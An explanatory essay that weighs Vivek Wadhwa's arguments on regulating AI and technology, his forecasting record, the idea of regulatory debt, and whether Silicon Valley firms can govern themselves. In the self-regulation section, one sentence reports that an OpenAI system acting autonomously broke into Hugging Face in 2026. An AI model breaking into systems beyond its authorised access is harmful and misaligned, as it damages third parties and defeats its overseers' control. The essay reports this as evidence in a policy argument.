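# Vivek Wadhwa on regulating AI and the ethics of Silicon Valley

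## Who Vivek Wadhwa is and how he makes his case

Vivek Wadhwa is an Indian-American technology entrepreneur, academic and columnist. For more than a decade he has argued that law and ethics fall behind fast-moving technology, including in *Laws and Ethics Can’t Keep Pace with Technology*, published in MIT Technology Review in April 2014. At first he wanted the makers of technology to lead the debate about rules, but in September 2023 he and Vinita Gupta wrote in Fortune that Silicon Valley's elites could not be trusted with the future of AI. Both claims rely on his standing as an insider and his forecasts of where technology is going, so his career and his record as a forecaster affect how credible they are.

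### Career

Wadhwa was born in Delhi, studied computing at the University of Canberra and took an MBA at New York University in 1986. At the investment bank Credit Suisse First Boston, he led the development of a tool for building business software. The bank spent $150 million on the project. In 1990 it spun the technology off into a company, Seer Technologies, with $20 million from IBM, and Wadhwa became chief technology officer. In 1997 he founded a second company, Relativity Technologies, in North Carolina. It sold tools for modernising old programs written in COBOL. He left in 2004, and after a heart attack he turned to academic research.

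Biographies of Wadhwa rarely date his academic posts, so dated appearances are the best evidence of when he held them. At Duke University's engineering school, he was an adjunct professor and director of research at a centre for entrepreneurship. He still had the research title in September 2017, when Joanne Myers of the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, interviewed him for *The Driver in the Driverless Car with Vivek Wadhwa* (2017). He was a fellow of Stanford's Rock Center for Corporate Governance by October 2013.

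Wadhwa was first a senior research associate at Harvard Law School's Labor and Worklife Program, a post that MBRF's *Vivek Wadhwa*, a profile from a Dubai foundation, lists as past. In May 2022 he was a distinguished fellow of the same program, according to Worldwide Speakers Group's *Vivek Wadhwa* (2022). Carnegie Mellon's engineering college had made him a distinguished fellow by September 2017. The 2022 biography also lists him as a professor at Carnegie Mellon, but Startups USA's *Vivek Wadhwa* gives the more exact title of adjunct professor. He no longer holds the Harvard or Carnegie Mellon posts, which Executive Speakers' *Vivek Wadhwa*, a booking page for his talks, lists as former.

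The post closest to his subject was at Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation (not an accredited university) that teaches executives and founders about rapidly improving technologies. The World Economic Forum's *Vivek Wadhwa* lists him as Singularity's vice-president of academics and innovation, and Startups USA lists him as its head of faculty. By 2017 he was an adjunct there.

Wadhwa has built and sold software and has held many fellowships and adjunct posts, none of them in AI research. His academic studies dealt with immigrant founders, engineering education in India, China and the United States, and the age at which people start successful companies.

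### The kind of work it is

Wadhwa's writing on regulation is opinion journalism. His website's list *ethics, law, and security* has thirty columns on regulating technology, published between February 2016 and May 2023. Eleven ran in the Washington Post, six in Foreign Policy, five in Fortune, and the rest in outlets such as MarketWatch and VentureBeat. Only four have AI in the title. The others cover topics such as self-driving cars, gene editing, WhatsApp and the Equifax data breach. Fortune's *Vivek Wadhwa* page files his pieces under "Commentary". He has also written five popular books and gives frequent speeches. He reports no experiments on AI systems and no data of his own about them, so the columns are best judged as arguments.

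The 2017 interview shows how Wadhwa builds an argument. He asks Myers whether she wears glasses, tells her that if so she is already "enhanced", and moves on to hip replacements and retinal implants. Then he asks whether she would take a pill to rid a future child of a terrible hereditary disease, and she says yes. He asks whether she would also remove the family's migraines, and whether she would add 10 IQ points, or 100. Myers objects that they are on a slippery slope, which is the conclusion he was leading her to. The technique shows how hard it is to find a stopping point when each step looks harmless, but it doesn't establish where that point should be. Wadhwa acknowledges this: he can see the trend, he tells her, "but I don't have the solutions." In a Washington Post article about two years earlier, he had called for a moratorium on human gene editing, to give people time to learn what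 it could do.

### Business interests

Wadhwa also has money at stake in the technologies he writes about. He runs Vionix Biosciences, a start-up that aims to diagnose disease with AI. The company came to public notice in October 2023, when Mint's *Vivek Wadhwa's new venture aims to use breath to detect cancer* (2023) described the project as a long shot. A month later, Wadhwa described it himself in a Fortune column, *Vivek Wadhwa is building the AI-powered anti-Theranos* (2023). (Theranos was the blood-testing company whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, raised $1.4 billion for devices that did not work.) His device turns water into a plasma, an electrically charged gas, and back again, using about as much energy as a hairdryer. Biological matter in the sample produces a pattern of light, and an AI system has to learn which patterns go with which diseases. The science came from a Chilean company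 he had invested in more than ten years earlier. He thought he could build early versions for $1 million. The column describes plans but gives no test results.

Training the AI would take tens of thousands of medical samples for each disease marker, which was a large part of his reason for moving the work to India. Indian pathology laboratories could supply them cheaply, he wrote, with patients' informed consent and privacy protection. Engineers also cost far less there, and he praised the Indian government for supporting AI companies "rather than creating hurdles with regulation".

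That phrase seems at odds with the column he had published with Gupta two months earlier. The two positions can be reconciled, since a person might want strict rules for the largest AI companies and light ones for a small diagnostics firm whose products doctors can check. But he does not draw that distinction in the Vionix column, where he writes about regulation as a founder does, as a cost to the business. His enthusiasm for India has since become a theme of its own. In StratNews Global's *Will India Bring the Revolution in Cancer Detection?*, he promoted Vionix from a leading public hospital in New Delhi, and in May 2025 he argued in Fortune that India, more than America, was the best hope for innovation in health care. He has a company working in India, which is relevant to that argument.

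Wadhwa's other commercial interest is paid speaking. Executive Speakers quotes a fee of $30,000 to $50,000 for a talk. His topics include using AI for "exponential business growth" and finding "trillion-dollar opportunities", as well as some of the dangers. Selling these talks gives him a commercial reason to describe change as very fast, whatever he thinks of its effects. His description may still be right, but this incentive is a reason to check it against figures.

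### Exponential technology and the price of a genome

Wadhwa calls the technologies he worries about "exponential", by which he means that their performance or price improves by a steady factor over each period. A price of $1,000 that halves every year falls to $500 after one year and to about $1 after ten. Legislators and others who expect next year's change to be about as large in absolute terms as last year's will keep being surprised.

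The 2014 column has a vivid example. Sequencing a full human genome, which means reading out all of a person's DNA, cost $100 million in 2002 and $1,000 in 2014, and it "might cost less than a cup of coffee by 2020". The two prices differ by a factor of 100,000. Since 2 multiplied by itself 16.6 times is about 100,000, the price halved 16.6 times in 144 months, or once every 8.7 months. As a formula:

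cost after *t* months = starting cost × (1/2)^(*t*/8.7)

Over six more years at that rate, the price would halve another 8.3 times, which divides it by about 316. A $1,000 genome would then cost $3.16 in 2020. The comparison to a cup of coffee was therefore a literal projection of the 2002 to 2014 rate.

It did not continue. The standard cost series comes from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the US government body that funds much of this work. Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* gives the institute's figures for 2020 as $606 to $942, roughly 200 to 300 times the extrapolated price. Part of the error came from Wadhwa's starting figures. The official cost was $95 million in September 2001 but $61 million to $70 million in 2002, and in 2014 it was still $4,000 to $5,700. It first dropped below $1,000 in November 2019. But the forecast would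 still have been far too low with the correct figures. The official costs for spring 2002 and spring 2014 imply a halving every 10.5 months, which would put the price of a genome at about $42 in 2020.

The larger error was to treat the fall as one steady process. Splitting the official series into periods gives very different rates:

| Period | Cost per genome at start and end | Average time to halve |
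|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 19.5 months |
| October 2007 to January 2012 | $7.1 million to $7,666 | 5.2 months |
| January 2012 to May 2022 | $7,666 to $562 | 33 months |

Under Moore's Law, the computer industry's rule of thumb, computing power doubles every 24 months. Sequencing costs fell slightly faster than that pace until 2007, far faster for about four years, and more slowly since. NHGRI dates the plunge to January 2008, when its sequencing centres replaced the older Sanger method with "next-generation" machines. The centres could make that switch only once, so an average taken across it doesn't describe the years before or after.

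NHGRI estimates the series by scaling the cost of reading a million DNA letters up to the size of a human genome, and it leaves out the work of interpreting the result. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that a single curve can still describe the field, because newer machines that read longer stretches of DNA cost more and produce more useful data.

The official figures end at $562 in May 2022, and more recent numbers come from companies. In February 2026 Element Biosciences offered a machine that reads a genome for $100, compared with $200 for its rival Illumina (Human Progress, *San Diego Startup Goes Toe to Toe With Gene Sequencing Giant Illumina*, 2026). In October Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome. These are the sellers' figures for running their own machines, and customers pay more. Human Longevity (2026), for example, charges $599 for a genome of clinical quality. NHGRI warns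 that companies differ in what they count and that a price can be above or below the actual cost. None of these figures is as low as the price of a coffee, which Wadhwa predicted a genome would reach by a date now more than six years past.

He was right about the direction, and he qualified the forecast with "might". His other dated forecasts have a similar record. In September 2017 he told Myers that self-driving cars would be fully autonomous in "two, three, or four years". Within that time Waymo was running driverless taxis in part of the Phoenix area, but nobody had a car that could drive itself everywhere. According to one of his talk descriptions, very few Fortune 500 companies would remain on that list into the early 2020s, but most did. His curves are better evidence that something will become cheap or common than of when that will happen.

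This hurts his case more when an argument depends on timing. The worry that companies will misuse people's genetic data is about as pressing if sequencing a genome costs $600 as if it costs $3. But a wrong date does much more damage to an argument that lawmakers have only a few years left before some threshold.

### Three terms

Law lag is the claim that legal rules change more slowly than the technologies they should cover, which leaves gaps. A practice can then be legal simply because nobody had thought of it when legislators wrote the rule. The claim is about relative speed, so it can hold even for a technology that improves slowly.

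Self-regulation means that an industry sets and polices its own rules. A company may publish commitments and invite auditors, but no outsider can force it to keep those commitments. Defenders argue that the industry knows more than outsiders do, while critics argue that it has an interest in lenient rules.

David Collingridge described the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to control early on, when its effects are still unknown. By the time they are known, people and businesses depend on it, which makes it hard to control. Anyone who wants to regulate early, as Wadhwa usually does, therefore has to rely on forecasts, and the genome example shows how wrong a confident-looking forecast can be.

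### His main texts on regulation

Wadhwa often writes with others, but the lists on his website leave out co-authors. "Not listed" in the table means a column appears there without a byline. Wadhwa's *Ethics, Law, and Security* extends the record to September 2024.

| Date | Title | Outlet | Co-author |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | *Laws and Ethics Can't Keep Pace with Technology* | MIT Technology Review | None |
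| March 2016 | *Apple vs. FBI: ... laws can't keep up with tech* | Washington Post | Not listed |
| 2017 | *The Driver in the Driverless Car* | Book | Alex Salkever |
| March 2021 | *The World Must Regulate Tech Before It's Too Late* | Foreign Policy | Not listed |
| July 2021 | *Killer Flying Robots Are Here. What Do We Do Now?* | Foreign Policy | Not listed |
| April 2022 | *How to End the Harm Caused by Unchecked Algorithms* | National Interest | Not listed |
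| August 2022 | *Why Quantum Computing Is Even More Dangerous Than Artificial Intelligence* | Foreign Policy | Not listed |
| March 2023 | *... the world needs a peaceful NATO for science and technology* | Fortune | Not listed |
| May 2023 | *How to prevent quantum-A.I. hybrids from taking over the world* | Fortune | Not listed |
| September 2023 | *Silicon Valley's elites can't be trusted with the future of AI* | Fortune | Vinita Gupta |
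| September 2024 | *The future is charging at us* | Fortune | None |

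## The argument that law and ethics cannot keep pace with technology

Wadhwa's 2014 column in MIT Technology Review is short, and most of it consists of examples. The reasoning that connects them comes largely from Preeta Bansal, a former general counsel in the White House, whom he quotes. Put in order, it has five steps:

1. Law at its best is "codified ethics", a phrase Bansal credits to Gandhi. It writes down what the members of a society already accept as right and wrong.
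2. People therefore have to reach a social consensus before they can write good law.
3. Consensus is slow. Europeans argued about who owns ideas for about 300 years after the printing press arrived, and only then did Britain pass the first copyright statutes. American privacy law began in the late nineteenth century, after newspapers had started to print personal information.
4. Technology now brings changes in decades, or even years, that once took centuries.
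5. So the gaps between what people can do and what the law covers keep getting wider.

Others, including The Bridge (2018), call this "the pacing problem". Two years after the column, Wadhwa (2016) went further in *Benefit or Bane?*, writing that the gaps were "expanding exponentially". This is hard to interpret because there is no unit for measuring legal gaps. The price of sequencing a genome halved many times between 2002 and 2014, but not every halving raised a new legal question. New questions tend to arise when a machine does something for the first time or becomes cheap enough for a new group of people to use. The more modest claim in step 5 does not depend on the gaps growing exponentially.

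### Printing and privacy

The printing press is his main evidence for step 3, but it supports that step poorly. Venice granted a German printer, Johannes of Speyer, a five-year monopoly in 1469, about twenty years after Gutenberg began printing. Kostylo (2008), in *Commentary on Johannes of Speyer's Venetian monopoly (1469)*, counts at least 254 printing privileges in the city by 1526. Many gave one printer the sole right to sell a particular text, which is much of what copyright does.

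Other authorities also moved early, with worse aims. Dickinson (2026) recounts in *Law Proofing the Future* that the Catholic Church required approval before publication and the English Crown licensed printers. No general law gave authors rights in their own work until Britain's Statute of Anne in 1710. By then, governments had been regulating printing for more than two centuries without waiting for agreement about who owns ideas.

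Privacy is a better example, though agreement came much faster. The lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published their article on the right to privacy in 1890. New York's highest court refused to recognise such a right in 1902, when a young woman sued over the use of her portrait to advertise flour. The decision was unpopular, and the state legislature passed a privacy statute the next year, thirteen years after the article. The time people need to agree therefore varies a great deal.

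### If good law has to wait

Wadhwa quotes Bansal in a column meant to alarm, but her premise is a reason for patience. She accepts the delay. "That is how it must be," she says, because law gets its legitimacy from agreement. If she is right, legislators who hurry will write down opinions that most people don't yet hold, or the opinions of whoever asked for the law. This problem resembles the Collingridge dilemma, except that here early legislators lack agreement as well as knowledge.

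Venice's 1469 monopoly on the whole art of printing in the city and its territories shows what can go wrong. Kostylo thinks Venice would never have become Europe's fastest-growing publishing centre if the monopoly had run for its full five years. It lapsed because its holder, Johannes, died within months, and the government never again gave a printer such wide protection.

*Future-Proofing Law* (Chander, 2017) describes how five American states passed laws within a year allowing delivery robots on pavements, after lobbying by one manufacturer, Starship Technologies. Starship's robot weighed about 40 pounds. Virginia set a limit of 50 pounds, three other states 80, and Ohio 90. A competitor, Marble, made a robot that weighed more than 80 pounds, which was too heavy for four of the five states. One Wisconsin legislator apparently chose the limit by doubling the weight of Starship's robot. Legislatures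 can therefore act quickly when a company wants a law, but acting quickly for that reason doesn't produce codified ethics.

Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, draws the broadest conclusion from such cases, that legislators should rarely write special rules for a new technology. He argues that general law on fraud, negligence and contract already applies, while special statutes tend to protect established firms and go out of date. His historical cases support this less well than he suggests. People feared the printing press, novels and comic books because of what others might read, whereas software that screens out older job applicants harms particular people in a way that has little to do with censorship. His claim about general law is more useful because it can be checked against Wadhwa's own examples.

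### Leaving it to courts, or to the public

Wadhwa had reported one way around this difficulty before 2014. An early column, carried by VentureBeat and listed on his website as *Ethics in the age of acceleration* (The Washington Post, July 2013), opens with a disabled Vietnam veteran whose 450-pound mobility device an airline damaged in 2009. He was bedridden for more than nine months. The airline offered to pay for the repair, as it would for a wheelchair. His lawyer, Linda Glenn, persuaded the insurance adjuster that the device worked as part of his body, and the veteran accepted a better offer.

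Wadhwa then turns to Bansal, who asks who should fill the gap in governance, whether nation-states are still the right unit, and whether courts or legislatures should make the rules. She notes that common-law courts have been important in periods of rapid change. Judges decide actual disputes one at a time, so they do not have to anticipate every scenario. Wadhwa does not endorse this view. "Whatever the answer to these questions," he writes, norms will have to adapt faster.

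Case-by-case law requires less forecasting, which is an advantage given how Wadhwa's own forecasts turned out. But someone must first be hurt, find a lawyer, and pursue the case until a judge rules. The veteran's case, for example, ended in a private settlement, so it set no precedent for later passengers.

His other answer is public deliberation. In August 2016, he wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Technology could be the best or worst thing that happened to inequality* that citizens must tell policy-makers which choices to make. By December, after the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election, he had less faith in them. "We can't rely on our political leaders for change," he wrote in a column carried by NDTV, arguing that everyone must therefore learn about technology and take part in decisions.

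Wadhwa and Salkever (2017) develop the idea at book length in *The Driver in the Driverless Car*. Salkever did much of the research and writing, as Wadhwa acknowledged in the second edition (2019). Their evidence that the public can prevail is the defeat of two US bills against online piracy, when millions of people emailed and called Congress. It is a fair example of public pressure, but Google and Wikipedia also campaigned against the bills, and stopping a law is easier than getting a divided public to agree on a new one.

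To structure the discussion, the book puts three questions to any technology:

- Could everyone benefit from it equally?
- How do its risks compare with its rewards?
- Does it make people more autonomous or more dependent?

According to the review site Mal Warwick on Books, only driverless vehicles and solar power pass without reservation. The result for driverless vehicles is surprising, because Wadhwa and Salkever expect them to eliminate millions of drivers' jobs.

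Take the equality question and apply it to an AI program that screens job applications. Almost any such program *could* benefit everyone, so the question only becomes useful with a measure attached. American regulators have had one since 1978. Under their four-fifths rule, they generally treat a hiring test as suspect if one group's pass rate is below 80% of the highest group's. Suppose the program passes 200 of 1,000 men and 140 of 1,000 women:

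pass rate for women ÷ pass rate for men = 14% ÷ 20% = 0.70

The program fails. But if the recruiters it replaced had passed 20% of men and only 12% of women, a ratio of 0.60, the program would be an improvement despite being unequal. Whether to allow it depends on whether it is compared with perfect equality or with those recruiters, and the question as worded leaves that open. The question gives a public debate a starting point, but people could still disagree at the end.

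### What happened to his cases

Wadhwa wrote in 2014 that employers may get into trouble for asking applicants about religion, yet can use social media to filter them by their beliefs. This was partly wrong at the time, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits rejecting applicants for their religion, however the employer learns of it. Federal law does not generally protect the political views of private-sector workers, but that gap existed before Facebook.

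*Mobley v. Workday* has since tested whether the old statutes cover hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful job applications through its platform. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let him pursue claims that the software had a discriminatory effect. She accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers using its software. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over forty nationwide. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated, and the company denies doing so.

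So a judge was willing to apply statutes from 1964, 1967 and 1990 to an algorithm, much as Dickinson would expect. The case needed a determined plaintiff and a legal theory about agents to get that far, and rejected applicants seldom know how a program scored them. Government enforcement has meanwhile weakened for reasons unrelated to the speed of technology. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on discriminatory effects.

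Wadhwa objected that a lender could turn people down because of their Facebook friends' payment records. Federal law has required lenders since the 1970s to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down, and it prohibits discrimination by race or sex, but it has no general ban on judging applicants by their friends.

Wadhwa was more clearly right about genetic data. He warned that testing companies' contracts let them use and sell customers' genetic information, and he named 23andMe, though in connection with a separate dispute with regulators. In March 2025 the company filed for bankruptcy, with the data of about 15 million customers among its assets. The drug company Regeneron won an auction with a bid of $256 million. A non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, then offered $305 million, and a judge approved that sale in June. More than two dozen states had sued to stop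 any sale without customers' consent.

The outcome was milder than many customers had feared. The buyer promised to keep the existing privacy policy and to let people delete their data. The court also appointed an independent ombudsman to examine the sale of personal information, as bankruptcy law provides. But the protection depended heavily on the company's own policy and on which bidder won. Federal health-privacy rules generally don't cover firms that sell tests directly to consumers, and eleven years after the column, Congress had not passed a law to cover them.

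**Self-driving cars.** Wadhwa asked what happens when a car's software fails and it hits a pedestrian. Tesla's 2015 release of its Autopilot driver-assistance system surprised federal regulators, according to Chander, and no federal rule required approval beforehand. In August 2025 a Miami jury, applying ordinary liability law, found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a car on Autopilot killed a young woman standing by the road, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. Wadhwa had told the Carnegie Council that he wanted manufacturers to bear liability, and the verdict came close to that. But it came six years after her death, and because Autopilot still relied on a human driver, it is weaker evidence of how courts would treat cars with nobody at the wheel.

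### Regulatory debt

A rival explanation is that legislatures leave these gaps by choice. Asad Ramzanali and Anna Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) provides the best recent basis for it. Ramzanali was chief of staff at the White House science and technology office, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *The Race to Regulate New Tech* (2026). The paper borrows the idea of "technical debt" from programmers, who take shortcuts to meet a deadline and find each later feature harder to build. Governments accumulate regulatory debt in the same way when they rely on laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing suitable ones.

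Their example is from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. It lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. They trace the problem to markets that Congress never properly regulated, including data brokers, app stores and cloud computing. AI companies now build on all of these, so a law covering only frontier models would leave much of the problem in place.

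One of Wadhwa's own examples of law lagging behind technology can also be read as a limit Congress chose. In March 2016 he wrote a Washington Post column about the dispute between Apple and the FBI, with "laws can't keep up with tech" in its title. The FBI wanted Apple to write software to help it get into a dead attacker's iPhone, and relied on the All Writs Act of 1789. Although the Act's age makes this look like an extreme case of law lag, Congress had passed a law on wiretapping digital networks in 1994 and had limited what it demanded of companies on encryption. In a similar case in Brooklyn that February, a magistrate judge refused the government's request partly because Congress had considered such powers and not granted them. The FBI dropped its case against Apple in March after finding another way into the phone.

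The gap in genetic discrimination law also reflects legislators' choices rather than the pace of technology. Wadhwa complained that the federal act of 2008 leaves out life, disability and long-term-care insurance. Congress knew about those kinds of insurance when it wrote the act, and Florida's legislature closed the gap for all three in 2020 without needing new technology.

Congress has drafted many AI laws. Dickinson cites a count of more than 150 federal bills on AI in the two years to January 2025. But Congress lacks the capacity to turn them into good law, and it cut much of that capacity itself. Lenhart (2026), in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, writes that committees have just over half as many staff as at their peak in the early 1990s. Congress also stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Tudor (2026), in *It’s Time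 to Bring Back Congress’s Nerd Squad*, argues for reviving it, as does the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026). R Street is a free-market think tank that opposes much AI regulation, so the view that Congress lacks capacity isn't limited to people who want stricter rules.

Some gaps in the law have stayed open for decades, and states have acted where Congress has not. If the speed of technology were the main cause, old gaps would close as people got used to a technology, and places facing the same technology would be about equally late to regulate it. The evidence therefore favours regulatory debt as an explanation of why laws are missing. Regulatory debt does less to explain why laws that do pass go out of date, and Europe is the better test of that.

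### Europe and the United States

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The draft sorted AI systems by how people would use them and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those during the negotiations. The act came into force in August 2024, but its bans on certain uses applied only from February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models from August 2025. Rules for high-risk uses, including hiring software, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for hiring and similar uses, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

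*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026, compares three major US federal proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December. A fourth, more drastic bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, appeared in September. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) attacks it. The state laws in the table are those Ramzanali and Lenhart describe.

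| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with duties starting in stages | Bans some uses; sets duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Federal proposal | New regulator and evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Federal proposal | Government approval before release of an advanced model |
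| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for models' unintended actions |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Federal bill | A ban on artificial superintelligence |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | State laws | Largest developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents |
| Illinois AI safety law | State law, audit duty still to start | Frontier developers must hire independent auditors |

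European legislators had the political will that Congress has lacked, but they still had to rework the AI Act while negotiating it. That is good evidence for a limited version of Wadhwa's claim, that fast-changing technology makes detailed laws hard to write and soon outdated. It does little to show that legislatures cannot act, since the European Union and several American states have done so.

Passing one of the federal bills would not end the delay either. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, seven months after the latest date the Commission proposed for hiring software. The current Congress ends in January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress changed by the November elections, a shift that the R Street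 Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026) calls "decisive".

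## Whether Silicon Valley can be trusted to govern itself

While Congress waits, AI companies decide for themselves how carefully to test a model and when to release it. Wadhwa first hoped that the makers of technology would lead the debate about rules and later came to distrust them, but the two views overlapped. In the spring of 2018 he published both within two months.

### From Doudna to Facebook

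In *Benefit or Bane?*, a 2016 column for the engineering educators' magazine ASEE Prism, Wadhwa urged engineers to follow the example of Jennifer Doudna, the Berkeley biochemist whose team developed the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9. Doudna had lain awake wondering whether to stay out of the argument over the technology, then asked for a pause so that society could discuss it. Wadhwa wanted engineers to explain the good and the bad in their inventions, join the ethical debates and help write policy. He conceded that engineers are rarely experts on the social effects of technology, but he thought policymakers were "even more clueless".

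Doudna's example is less encouraging than Wadhwa made it sound. She had co-founded companies to commercialise CRISPR, but they lost little from the pause she wanted, because it applied to changing human embryos, which was not their business. The pause also depended on every other scientist observing it. In November 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and Wadhwa published a MarketWatch column that month on how a scientist had transgressed "a moral boundary". Doudna could only appeal to He's conscience, but a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

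By then Wadhwa had given up on appeals to Facebook. In March 2018 he wrote *Facebook may have a 'determining role' in genocide and must be regulated* for VentureBeat, drawing most of his evidence from two scandals. United Nations investigators had blamed Facebook for helping to stir up hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, had acquired 50 million American user profiles, reportedly to help Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Wadhwa wanted heavy fines for every hate-speech violation, European-style consent rules for personal data, and bans on political advertising and on selling data to third parties.

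The Myanmar evidence has held up fairly well. Lawfare explains that many people there thought of Facebook as the whole internet, and that its algorithms favoured whatever drew the most engagement, including extremist posts. The UN's later wording was a little more cautious, calling social media's role "significant" and Facebook a "useful instrument", according to Crystal (2023), writing for the Carnegie Endowment. Myanmar's army did the killing, but Facebook admitted in November 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using its service to incite violence. The Cambridge Analytica case is good evidence of harm to privacy but poor evidence of harm to elections, since nobody has shown that the profiles changed a result.

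In this column, Wadhwa gives two explanations of Facebook's conduct that call for different remedies. Early on he writes that the company isn't knowingly supporting anything malicious and may not understand what its automated tools do. Later he accuses it and other platforms of "consciously turning their users into addicts" to make their advertising more valuable. Critics can correct ignorance by explaining the harm, but a company that already knows about the harm and profits from it needs another reason to stop.

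### The recantation and the award speech

On 17 April 2018 the Washington Post published Wadhwa's recantation, which Gulf News reprinted as *I was wrong. Too much tech is ruining lives*. The recantation is narrower than that title suggests. He had been a "cheerleader" for social media in 2014 and now believed that it had left people lonelier and less happy. He cites research that Facebook had publicised, in which ten minutes of passive reading lowered people's mood. He leaves out the other half of Facebook's summary, that people who exchanged messages and comments with close friends tended to feel better. A later experiment modestly supports him. Hunt Allcott and other economists paid Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The users became slightly happier, though they also knew less about the news.

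Insiders' testimony seems to have moved Wadhwa as much as the data. He draws on Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, who compared the menus in apps to a magician's trick because users feel free to choose among options the designer has picked. Other insiders were already criticizing the industry. Two days earlier, in *Is Facebook causing the end of happiness?*, Wadhwa (2018) had described a rapid change of opinion among the technology elite over the previous six months, and singled out Roger McNamee, an investor who had mentored Mark Zuckerberg.

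The remedies Wadhwa proposed in April were products, and he did not mention law. He suggested a paid version of Facebook without advertising, and a "Focus Mode" for phones that would silence notifications and hide apps. Both now exist in some form. Apple added Focus to the iPhone in 2021 without any government requiring it, and could do so at little cost because it makes most of its money from devices. Meta, Facebook's parent company, depends on advertising. It began selling an ad-free subscription in Europe in November 2023, in response to European courts and regulators restricting its use of personal data for advertising.

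A month after the recantation, Wadhwa accepted an award from Silicon Valley Forum. In his speech, which Inc42 published as *Why I am Silicon Valley's Greatest Critic And Fan*, he said that policymakers and academics "don't understand enough to take the lead", so the creators of technologies must lead the discussions on "ethics, regulations, and controls". This seems to conflict with the March column, in which he trusted governments to set fines and ban whole categories of advertising. He may have meant that companies should lead the discussion and governments should make the rules, but by July he was writing that Facebook "should be forced to shut down WhatsApp and fix it", which would leave the company little room to lead.

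His evidence that the Valley can reform was personal. He had criticised it for shutting out women and Black and Hispanic founders. An investor friend warned him to stop if he wanted to succeed there, but he carried on at his wife's urging, and eventually, he said, many of the leaders listened. This is a fair point about the culture, but a company gives up much less by listening to a critic of hiring and investment than by abandoning the business model he had attacked in March.

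### Incentives, knowledge and character

Wadhwa took a harsher tone towards AI companies. In *Why Quantum Computing Is Even More Dangerous Than Artificial Intelligence*, an August 2022 column mostly about quantum computing, he and the legal scholar Mauritz Kop wrote that Google and Meta had become "judge and jury in all things AI" and were silencing their own engineers. In the best-known case, Google parted with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, within three months of each other in 2020 and 2021, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Google maintained that Gebru had resigned.

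A year later, in *Silicon Valley's elites can't be trusted with the future of AI*, Wadhwa and Gupta (2023) argued against trusting OpenAI head Sam Altman and his peers because profit drives them, they are out of touch with the world, and they often have a "god complex".

The argument about profit is the best supported, though the column itself offers little evidence for it. Wadhwa and Gupta mention the market power of Google, Amazon and Facebook, and note that Elon Musk had distanced himself from OpenAI over its pursuit of profit. Musk's criticism is weak evidence because he had announced a rival company, xAI, that July. Much better evidence came in 2026, after an OpenAI system acting autonomously broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times then reported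 from company emails that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier, and that executives had called for faster testing.

The pursuit of profit can also make a company cautious. Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its products. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a commercial reason to prevent it. How far the profit motive can be trusted therefore depends on how much of the damage the company has to pay for, which is largely a matter of law.

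Wadhwa's argument about what Silicon Valley knows needs a distinction that he made in 2016 and then dropped. Engineers may know more than anyone about how a system works and still know very little about what it will do to a society. Facebook's record in Myanmar is a strong example, since in early 2015 the company had only two reviewers who could read Burmese. Wadhwa and Gupta use a much weaker example in their column. They write that in January 2023 Altman told an audience in India that the country was not capable of building a ChatGPT. He actually made the remark in June, when an investor asked whether a small Indian team with $10 million could build something comparable. Altman said it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI on training such models, and added that it was their job to try anyway. He was boasting about money and computing power more than judging India. Wadhwa and Gupta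 also note that Indian scientists had been key players in building the leading models and that the heads of Google, Microsoft and IBM were Indian, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that these companies are cut off from the country.

The charge of a "god complex" rests mostly on the same remark. Even if it were right, it would add little, because a modest chief executive would face the same competitors and investors. The leaders also differ. Duball describes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as the loudest voice for slowing the development of frontier models. If outsiders can't tell in advance which leaders will keep their word, that is a reason for outside checks whether or not any of them is arrogant.

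### The case for leaving it to the companies

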